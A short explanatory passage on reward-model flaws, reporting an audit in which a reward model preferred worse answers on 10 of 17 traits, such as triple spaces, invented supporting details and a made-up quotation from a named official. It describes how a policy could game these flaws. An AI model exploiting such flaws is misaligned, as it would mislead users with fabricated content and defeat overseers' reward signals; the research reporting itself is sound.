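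Both kinds of result cover only the traits researchers chose to measure. Lamparth and colleagues tracked confidence and a form of flattery, but they cite an independent audit that tested the same reward model for 17 other traits. For 10 of them, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that a stronger language model judged worse. These 10 included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy could exploit any of them without changing the length or stated confidence of its answers.
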